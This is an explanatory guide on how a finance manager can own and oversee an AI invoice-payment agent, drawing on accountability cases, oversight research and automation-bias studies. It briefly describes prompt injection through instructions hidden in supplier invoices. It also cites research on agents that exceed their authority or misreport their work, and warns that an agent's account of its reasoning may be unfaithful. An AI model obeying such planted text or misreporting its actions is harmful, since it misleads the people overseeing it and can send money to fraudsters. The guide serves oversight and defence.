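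One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber designed the system not to use emergency braking to lessen a collision and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact.

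The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. A prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

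The operator deserved some of the blame, because she could have braked and wasn't watching the road. But Uber had left her alone in the car to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and had made her attention the last protection against a fatal error. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had causal power but lost the attention that self-control requires, and her employer had done too little to help her keep it. A finance manager who has 36 seconds to check each invoice is in a similar position.

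Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that the evidence mostly contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. People often defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they frequently make the result worse. Requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it reassures people that a flawed system is safe to use and moves the blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. For example, after police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

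A company would make the same mistake if its directors approved the invoice agent because "a manager checks it" and never asked whether the agent was good enough to handle payments. Green proposes requiring the institution to justify the system first, including with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then putting that justification to public review. If a system needs a great many overrides, the institution should improve it or stop using it.

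Green's evidence concerns government algorithms that make predictions or recommendations, and "human oversight" in the article means a person judging each output as it is produced. An owner who can take away an agent's tools or keep it out of service has powers beyond this kind of oversight. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to an owner who can only approve or refuse each output.

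There is still a good case for making one person answerable. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say who was responsible for its failure. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties are involved at different stages of an agent's life, and recommends defining each party's responsibilities clearly. One owner who understands the invoice agent and expects to answer for it would close the gap in responsibility between the developer and the finance department. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable can make overseers more attentive but also more stressed.

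US aviation law has long used this approach. The pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish criticises the rule because automation has taken over much of the control while the responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But the rule at least gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility, whereas an entry in a company register gives an owner no authority. Naming one owner is sensible if that person gets powers to match the responsibility and the people who chose and built the agent remain responsible for their own decisions. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this, since two people can both be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions for responsibility.

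### Powers to obtain in writing

Before accepting, then, the manager should ask for five powers in writing, from someone senior enough to bind both finance and IT:

- To narrow the agent's permissions. IT removes a tool or lowers a payment limit within, for example, four hours of the manager's request. Nobody widens the permissions without the manager's agreement.
- To suspend the agent without asking first, including at the end of a quarter. The manager should not suffer for a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary.
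- To refuse or postpone an update. A new model or a rewritten set of instructions can make last month's experience of the agent a poor guide to this month's.
- To call on technical help, from a named engineer with time set aside for the purpose. The manager may be able to tell that a payment is wrong without being able to tell why.
- To decline the role, or to give it up later, if the company withholds any of the other powers or takes one away.

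A power granted in writing can still be unusable in practice. The manager could test this by asking IT to remove one of the agent's tools during a trial week and timing how long it takes. If it takes nine days, the manager finds out before the delay does much harm.

The company may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. For example, it might not let any single department block a security update. The manager can then accept a smaller role, such as responsibility for approving individual payments but not for changes to suppliers' bank details, as long as the document names the person responsible for the rest. Declining the role is harder for a junior employee whose own manager has proposed them, which is a reason to make declining an ordinary part of the procedure.

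### Owner records and handover

The directory that holds an agent's identity can record who is responsible for the agent, but the recorded role may not match the powers that person needs. In Entra Agent ID, the finance manager would be a sponsor rather than a technical owner. Microsoft separates the two roles so that people can oversee agents without excessive permissions. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* makes the sponsor accountable for reviews of the agent's access.

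The separation is a reasonable security measure, since a finance manager with administrator rights could accidentally do a lot of damage. However, it leaves the manager, as sponsor, able to disable the agent but not to change its settings, which is much the position described above. The written agreement should therefore name the technical owner and require them to act on the sponsor's requests.

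An agent's identity must have a sponsor when someone creates it. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, customers also need a continuing process for assigning sponsors as they deploy new agents. Administrators can look up each agent's owners and sponsors in Microsoft's admin centre. However, an agent that had a sponsor when it was created may not have a suitable one two years later.

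If the manager leaves the company, the agent may keep processing invoices, because it has its own identity and closing the manager's account need not stop it. The company loses the manager's knowledge of the agent, including any half-formed suspicion about a supplier. It may also lose the manager's powers over the agent, if the agreement gave them to the manager by name. If the technical owner leaves, the sponsor may have nobody to change the agent's settings until an administrator appoints a replacement.

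Software can transfer the role to the departing manager's boss or to a colleague, but it can't confirm that the new person has the time, understands the agent or has agreed to answer for it. The successor should make the same checks as the first owner and, if possible, work alongside them for a few weeks. If nobody has accepted the role by the manager's last day, the company should suspend the agent or restrict it to proposing payments that somebody else makes.

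Holidays create the same gap on a smaller scale. The agent will make more than 900 proposals in a fortnight, so the manager needs a deputy with the same powers.

### How much one person can oversee

Authority is of little use to an owner who has no time to exercise it. If a careful check of one payment proposal takes two minutes, checking all 2,000 would take about 67 hours a month. The manager's 20 hours would cover 600 proposals, 30% of the total, and leave no time for anything else. If the manager chose those 600 at random, they would contain about three of the ten faulty proposals on average, so even a manager who caught every error in them would let about seven through.

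The manager could ask for another 47 hours, or for colleagues to share the checking. A manager with the power to narrow the agent's permissions could solve the problem with less staff time. Suppose IT lets the agent pay without review only when the amount is small, the order matches and the bank account has not changed for a year, and 1,500 of the invoices meet these conditions. Checking the remaining 500 would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, leaving the manager over three hours for other work. Some errors will still occur among the 1,500, but the conditions limit how much each can cost. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale, so most owners will need some arrangement like this.

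A different calculation applies if the company asks the manager to own several agents. Researchers on robot supervision faced this question more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities needed to estimate it. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it to bring it back to its best. The formula is:

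fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent can run for 40 minutes before it needs 8 minutes of attention, the fan-out is (40 + 8) / 8 = 6. During those 40 minutes, its owner has time to attend to five other agents for 8 minutes each.

The real number will be lower than six, because the formula assumes identical agents that work independently and need help one at a time. If one agent can run alone for only 15 minutes, its owner has time to attend to one other agent in between, but not two. Two agents may also easily need help at once.

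Switching between agents also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that people need time to work out what a robot has been doing, and that its performance may keep falling while they do. If this adds two minutes to each 8-minute interaction, the ceiling drops from six to five. Olsen and Goodrich add that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember every robot's state and abilities. An owner at the ceiling is always busy and has no time to investigate anything unusual.

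The formula is probably also too generous for the invoice agent, because the agent's errors can be harder to notice than those of the robots in these studies. Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot stops when it meets a tree, so its operator can see that it needs help. An agent that is paying the wrong account may keep paying it. This is a silent defect, an error that raises no alarm and passes the routine checks. The owner should therefore base the neglect time on how long an unnoticed error could run before it did serious harm, which may be much less than the time before the agent asks for help.

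The formula also assumes that overseeing agents is the owner's whole job. An agent that needs 8 minutes of attention in every 48 takes up a sixth of the owner's time while it runs, or almost 27 hours if it runs throughout a 160-hour working month. With 20 hours a month for oversight, the finance manager could oversee one such agent for 120 hours a month and should turn down the other five.

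## What the owner must know about the agent and its work

Once the finance manager has the authority and the 20 hours, they should next learn about the invoice agent, before it makes a live proposal. No one can use everything there is to know about an agent, so each fact the manager learns should help them decide something. Article 14(4)(a) of the EU AI Act likewise covers only what is relevant.

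### The work and the agent's part in it

To approve or refuse a proposal, the manager has to know what makes a payment correct. At this company, the goods must have arrived, the amount must equal the order less any credit notes, the bank account must belong to the supplier, and nobody may have paid the invoice already. Some cases need a rule, such as whether to pay for 80 chairs when 80 of 100 arrive or wait for the rest. Two clerks may have handled this differently for years without much harm. But the agent will handle every part delivery, and if nobody has written a rule down, whatever it usually does may become company policy.

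IMDA recommends that overseers have enough domain expertise to evaluate an agent's actions. This expertise may help more than familiarity with agents, since programming skill predicted who caught defects in agents' work and experience with agents did not.

Whether an agent's work is correct also depends on how it reaches the result. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the failures into 23 types, including agents that exceeded their authority or misreported what they had done. They argue that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail the person who delegated the work. For example, the invoice agent might propose the right payment but also promise the supplier earlier payment next time. When defining correct work, the manager should specify whether the agent may make such promises.

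The manager also needs a list of everything the agent can read, change, send or spend, to decide whether to launch it with those permissions. The manager can use IMDA's risk factors to look for access to sensitive data or outside systems, the power to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. The list should come from the system that enforces the permissions, because a product description may be out of date. Someone should also check the list by testing the agent. The consultancy Knovel tested an agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, by logging in as users with restricted access and asking indirect questions about data those users weren't allowed to see.

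The owner must also know what text reaches the agent. Suppliers write the invoices, and a fraudster could hide an instruction in one, such as a request to use a new bank account. These attacks, called prompt injections, work because a language model can mistake text it is reading for instructions to follow. IMDA recommends mapping the paths that untrusted data can take through the system.

The owner also needs to know which other agents affect the agent's work. Suppose a purchasing agent writes the company's orders and sometimes copies quantities from suppliers' quotes without checking them. The invoice agent will then find that the invoice matches the order, but the match is little evidence that the quantity is right. The manager would have to decide whether to keep relying on that comparison.

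The manager can read the agent's instructions without technical help, and should read all of them to look for cases they leave out, such as credit notes. The manager also needs to know what the agent stores in memory, for how long, and who can correct it. Cyber Sierra, a company in Singapore, found that its questionnaire-answering agent made mistakes when its files included expired documents. Its engineers fixed this by adding dates and versions to the files, so that only current documents reached the agent. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it remembered a bank account that a supplier closed in March, so the manager might require it to always take bank details from the supplier's record, not from memory.

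### Knowing when the agent fails

Knowing that 0.5% of the agent's proposals are faulty can help the company decide whether to use the agent, but it doesn't help the manager decide which of today's hundred proposals to read.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) is an early experimental study of this problem. It examines people's mental models of how an AI system behaves, and in particular of its error boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, if the system recommends h(x) in case x, the error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the recommendation is correct and false when it isn't. The person's mental model is a guess at that function, based on the features of the case they can see.

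In one experiment, online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin erred.

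With these payoffs, a worker may gain little from knowing only Marvin's average accuracy. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its judgement earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. So if Marvin is right about 80% of all objects, accepting every judgement earns nothing on average. But a worker who also knows that Marvin is wrong about small circles and right about everything else can accept only the correct judgements, and earns 4 cents on four objects out of five.

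Workers did learn, but unevenly. One worker, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first concluded that it failed on small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones before finding the full pattern. Workers scored higher when the pattern was simple, and scores generally fell as objects had more visible features. Scattered errors were even harder to learn. The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% when Marvin erred only within the pattern, but stayed close to 50% when it was wrong 85% of the time within the pattern and 15% of the time outside it. One system can therefore be much harder to oversee than another with the same accuracy.

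The game was easier than the manager's job in one important way, because workers learned after every round whether they had been right. A manager who approves a payment to the wrong account may hear nothing for weeks. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the results probably overstate how well people learn. The manager shouldn't expect to learn the invoice agent's error boundary by working with it, and needs to measure that boundary before launch.

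Suppose the company runs the agent on last month's 2,000 invoices, without letting it pay anyone, and two clerks check the results. They find ten faulty proposals. Eight are among the 120 invoices that ask for payment to a new bank account, an error rate of 6.7%. The other two are among the remaining 1,880 invoices, a rate of about 0.1%. At two minutes each, the manager can read all 120 new-account invoices in four hours and has a chance to catch eight faults. Reading 600 invoices chosen at random would take all 20 hours, and they would contain about three faults.

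The two scattered faults are more like Marvin's errors outside the pattern. The manager is unlikely to learn to spot them, so a limit on the size of unreviewed payments is probably a better defence than more reading.

A small test could have missed all this. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 invoices has about a 37% chance of containing no errors (0.995^200). The test should also include plenty of the cases the manager worries about, even if they are rare in ordinary work. IMDA recommends running the same tests several times, because an agent may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next. The company has to do this testing itself, because IMDA's case studies give figures for time and money saved but not for how often the agents were wrong.

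Later research suggests that people won't find the pattern in an agent's failures by intuition. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier" because it can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. An agent that correctly handles a 40-page construction invoice may misread a one-line credit note.

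In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for chances to use it, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not depend significantly on whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams, although the researchers had expected errors on simple ones to put people off more. People evidently noticed how often the tool failed, but a manager deciding what to read also needs to notice where it fails.

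*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", short accounts of how a system performs on particular groups of cases, such as "wrong on one in 15 invoices with a new bank account". The manager should also look at the eight faulty proposals themselves. In a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that people who had encountered a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, though this may partly be because people can't report failures they didn't notice. The same users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes a similar approach to translation software, letting people experience errors and their consequences in a controlled setting instead of only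 telling them where the software goes wrong.

Even a well-informed owner may not improve on the agent's work. A 2024 meta-analysis, which *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. But an owner who knows where the agent fails can at least intervene there and leave the rest of its work alone.

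### What changes the agent's behaviour

An update can suddenly make the owner's understanding of the agent out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a problem of compatibility between an updated system and what its users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues report that an update can make a system more accurate and still make the person and the system perform worse as a team.

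Suppose there are ten faults a month, eight of them among the 120 invoices with new bank accounts. The manager reads those 120 and catches all eight, so two faulty payments go out. A new model then reduces the total to six, but all six are among invoices from long-standing suppliers, which the manager no longer reads. Six faulty payments now go out each month instead of two, although the agent has improved.

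The manager can detect this before the new version goes live by having IT run it on the same 2,000 invoices and list those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The list helps the manager decide whether to accept the update, postpone it or change which invoices to read.

Changes other than model updates may also call for a review. IMDA suggests that organisations define in advance what should trigger one, including changes to tools, business conditions or regulations, and any decline in performance. For the invoice agent, triggers might include a new tax rate, a merger between two suppliers or access to a new database. Small edits to the instructions can get a lighter review, but the manager still needs to know about them.

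### Evidence from outside the agent

Before approving a payment, the manager needs to know which evidence came from a source other than the agent. Suppose the approval request reads "Bank account verified". The agent wrote that sentence, so if it misread the account number, that error makes both the sentence and the payment wrong. The agent's explanation of its reasoning has the same weakness. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully reflect why the agent acted, and even experts can be deceived by an agent's account of its work.

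Most accounts departments have access to better evidence. The warehouse has its own record of deliveries, the bank may be able to check the account holder's name, and a clerk can phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. The number printed on the invoice is unreliable because a fraudster would have put their own number there.

The activity record is only partly independent of the agent. A log that the payment system writes whenever it receives a request is good evidence of what the agent did, but the agent's own account of its work is not. Terminal 3 routes every action of its payroll agent through separate secure hardware, which checks whether the agent has the authority to take that action. Terminal 3 also records each step, including blocked actions, in a log designed to reveal tampering. A finance manager may not need such an elaborate system, but should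 ask which software writes the log and whether the agent can edit it.

### How much the owner needs to know about the model

Like the recruiter, the manager does not need to know how a language model computes its next word. Some evidence even suggests that this knowledge can do harm.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. The second group understood the system better, but its letters contained more errors, a moderate and statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected fewer. In an exploratory analysis, they found that this group had also accepted more of the faulty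 suggestions, relative to the length of their letters. They suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

The result is only suggestive. The participants were new to such tools, and any careful reader could have found the errors. The results of an earlier eight-person pilot also pointed the other way, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the other group.

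AESIA takes the contrary view that people can't monitor software unless they know how its makers designed and built it. Research on older kinds of automation gives this some support. Rismani and colleagues cite work showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, are better at overriding it than those who know only how to operate the controls. Pilots also learn a good deal about how their aircraft's systems work.

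But knowing when cruise control will do the wrong thing is presumably what helps the driver. Bansal and colleagues similarly point out that an explanation can describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail. The two views are compatible if the owner learns the facts about the mechanism that predict errors. One such fact is that prompt injection is possible. Another is that an agent working from screenshots had difficulty reproducing long passages accurately in tests by Google and Singapore's government. A manager whose agent reads invoices this way should know that, and would have reason to check the long ones. The named engineer can look after the rest of the design, as long as somebody at the company or the vendor understands it.

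### What developers disclose

Much of this information has to come from the companies that make agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was publicly known about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. For each agent, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as its guardrails, the results of internal tests and any third-party testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries.

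Agents for business workflows, the group most like the invoice agent, had the highest share of blank entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, while nine agents had published capability test scores. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers of four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

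Developers often publish a system card, a document that describes a system's abilities, risks and test results, but it usually covers the underlying model rather than the agent. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards of their own. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

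Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze agents to show what a business customer may be unable to see. The customer fills in templates to build an agent, and HubSpot's platform chooses the model automatically. Customers can't inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way they will use it. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

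The index is limited as evidence about any one purchase. A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public, and a vendor may tell its customers more. Some developers will also have published more since the index was compiled. The index leaves out specialised products, so an agent sold only for invoices would not appear. The manager could not learn from even an excellent system card how often the agent misreads this company's credit notes.

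If information is missing, the manager should first ask the vendor for it and have the company put the important parts in the contract. These include the name of the model, notice before it changes, a log of every tool call and any test results for the complete agent. If the vendor refuses, the company's own tests can replace some of the missing results, though they can't reveal an unannounced update. IMDA advises organisations to consider another supplier or a narrower use when a product lacks features such as logging. The pharmaceutical company MSD takes a similar approach by default, restricting the agents in an outside vendor's software to that vendor's own systems.

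### A one-page sheet for the invoice agent

The manager can put the answers on one page before the launch. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its agents factsheets that list what each agent can and cannot do. An owner's sheet needs to cover more, because the owner has to make decisions as well as use the agent. The answers here continue the invented example.

| Question | Model answer | Decision it serves |
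|---|---|---|
| 1. What is a correct payment? | Goods received, amount equals the order less credit notes, account on the supplier's record, not already paid | Approve or refuse a proposal |
| 2. What can the agent read, change, send or spend? | It reads invoices, orders and supplier records, and enters payment proposals. It cannot edit bank details or send email. IT tested both limits last week. | Launch, or remove a tool first |
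| 3. Whose text reaches it, including from other agents? | Suppliers' invoices and emails. People write all the orders. | How far to trust a match between invoice and order |
| 4. What do its instructions leave open? | Nothing on part deliveries, which now go to a clerk | Change the instructions |
| 5. What does it remember? | Each supplier's usual cost code, for a year. Never bank details. | Correct or delete stored information |
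| 6. How often is it wrong on our invoices? | Ten times in last month's 2,000, and about the same in two repeat runs | Whether to use it, and how widely |
| 7. Where do the errors fall? | Eight of the ten were among 120 invoices with a new bank account | Which proposals to read |
| 8. What could change its behaviour, and who will tell me? | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model, and IT reruns the test | Accept or postpone an update |
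| 9. What evidence comes from outside the agent? | Warehouse records, the bank's check of the account name, a call to a number already on file | What to look at before approving |
| 10. What has the vendor not told us? | How it tested the complete agent. We rely on our own test and keep payments over €10,000 under review. | Narrow the use or change supplier |

The company can still start cautiously with some weak answers. If nobody has measured the error rate, for example, it could begin with 300 invoices a month and have the manager check every one, which would take ten hours. Two answers should stop the launch.

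One is an answer to question 2: "It should only be able to propose payments, but IT hasn't confirmed that." If the agent can also edit bank details or release money, the manager might check every proposal carefully while payments go out by another route. Without knowing the agent's permissions, nobody can set a sensible limit on the possible loss. The launch should wait until IT has produced the list of permissions and tried the forbidden actions.

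The other is an answer to question 9: "The agent checks the bank account and confirms it in its summary." The manager then could not tell a correct account from a fraudulent one that the agent had accepted, however long each check took. The company needs to add an independent check, such as the telephone call, and make sure the manager sees the result before the money goes out.

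## Training the owner against automation bias

By launch day, the finance manager knows which invoices the agent tends to get wrong and where to find evidence the agent didn't produce, but may still not use that knowledge. People often accept a machine's answer even when better evidence is on the same screen, and in nearly thirty years of experiments, researchers have found few reliable ways to prevent this through training.

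### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it, or in spite of evidence against it. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers. If the agent doesn't flag the duplicate and the manager approves both payments, the manager has made an error of omission. The manager makes an error of commission if he or she approves a payment on the agent's advice even though the bank has reported that the name on the new account doesn't match the supplier's.

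*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the classic experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. There were 100 of these events over eight flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

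On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who worked alone, so removing it would have reduced the number of correct responses.

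The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. A course that tells the finance manager that AI makes mistakes would teach something these students already believed.

A person can make an error of commission because they didn't look at the contrary evidence, looked at it but discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. A rule to always open the bank's report addresses only the first of these. People may also misremember what they saw. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with faulty automation, and found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The manager's sincere memory of checking an account is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

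### What makes the bias worse

A machine's good record probably makes its later mistakes harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

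Those differences are very large, but they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with none, so some of the gap may come from readers losing helpful advice. Every reader also began with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that good start contributed. The invoice agent's record is even more likely to make its owner complacent, since 199 of its 200 proposals are sound.

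Skill at the underlying work seems to offer some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes raised false alarms. The inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only seven when the AI raised false alarms on the same scans. The very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both times. The group was small, and in one study of pilots the more experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission, so a company shouldn't assume that an experienced accountant is safe from automation bias.

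Workload matters too. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature and proposed that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when manual tasks compete with the monitoring for a person's attention. Novices and experts both show it, and simple practice does not remove it. The students in Skitka's study had a competing task, because the joystick needed constant attention. For a manager, the competing task might be the monthly accounts, due at five o'clock, while 40 payments wait for approval in another window.

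The remaining problem is loss of skill, which gets worse over years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate, including the machine's failures. Operators therefore need at least as much skill as before, but they get little practice if they only watch. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented a loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Similarly, a manager who has processed invoices for ten years may spot an odd credit note at once, but may lose that ability after two years of clicking "allow", and the manager's successor may never have learned it.

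### Better judgement or more caution

Training can help a manager catch more faults either by making them better at telling faulty payments from sound ones or by making them more suspicious of all payments. Take the 120 invoices a month with new bank accounts, of which eight are faulty and 112 are sound. Suppose that before training the manager stops four of the faulty payments and wrongly holds six of the sound ones. After a good course, the manager stops six faulty payments and still holds six sound ones. After a frightening course, the manager also stops six faulty payments but holds 40 sound ones.

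The catch rate is 75% after either course, so anyone who counted only the faults caught would rate the two equally. But the false alarm rate, the share of sound payments wrongly stopped, stays at about 5% after the good course and rises to 36% after the frightening one, which leaves 34 more suppliers waiting for their money. Caution is less wasteful if the manager phones the supplier instead of refusing the payment, though 40 phone calls take up much of a day.

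In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals made both kinds of mistake. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed at adding numbers (for the job) or returning borrowed money (for the loan).

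About a third of these professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the generic AI and the fair one equally often, 55% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would have agreed with the AI about half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

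The overseers ignored a good deal of useful advice, but the advice still affected who was successful. People who decided alone favoured women, and those with the fair AI showed no preference by gender. Those with the generic AI favoured men over women and Germans over Italians, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people followed biased advice more closely than in the previous study. The 528 participants, all in the United States, screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when it was moderate. The two studies differ on how far people defer to AI, but neither gives employers much reason to expect recruiters to filter out a biased ranking.

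### Courses, warnings and practice

A general AI course is the easiest remedy to buy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training that included critically evaluating AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

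Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. But 20 hours of training, far more than most managers will get, did not make these doctors immune to automation bias. Rismani and colleagues' experiment with an AI writing assistant gives another reason to doubt that training helps, because the people who learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

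More specific training has done better. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly similar simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. The students received one of three kinds of training:

| What students learned | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
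| They must check it | 3.31 |
| People make errors of omission and commission with such aids, and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the training about the errors made a statistically significant difference, cutting wrong acceptance by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Ordering people to check had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen.

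None of the training reduced errors of omission, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A plausible reason is that no directive prompted them to remember their training during these events. The experiment counted only the errors, so it does not show whether trained students also ignored more of the aid's correct directives. That matters less here than it would for the manager, because the students could always use the gauges to determine whether a directive was correct.

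Using a system for longer doesn't count as training. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice even after several rounds with it and an explanation of how it worked. The online workers who used Marvin did learn to tell when it erred, but they found out after every round whether they had been right. The manager therefore needs practice cases with known answers.

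Those cases should include failures, because laboratory studies of automated aids suggest that a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of good performance. But a manager who has watched ten frauds in a row may hold every payment for a fortnight, so the cases should also include plenty of sound proposals. Medical schools have started to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a purpose-built application with a chatbot.

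In follow-up interviews, participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked feedback on their own and the AI's performance, and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Such data might have limited effect on people who put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, as these participants said they did.

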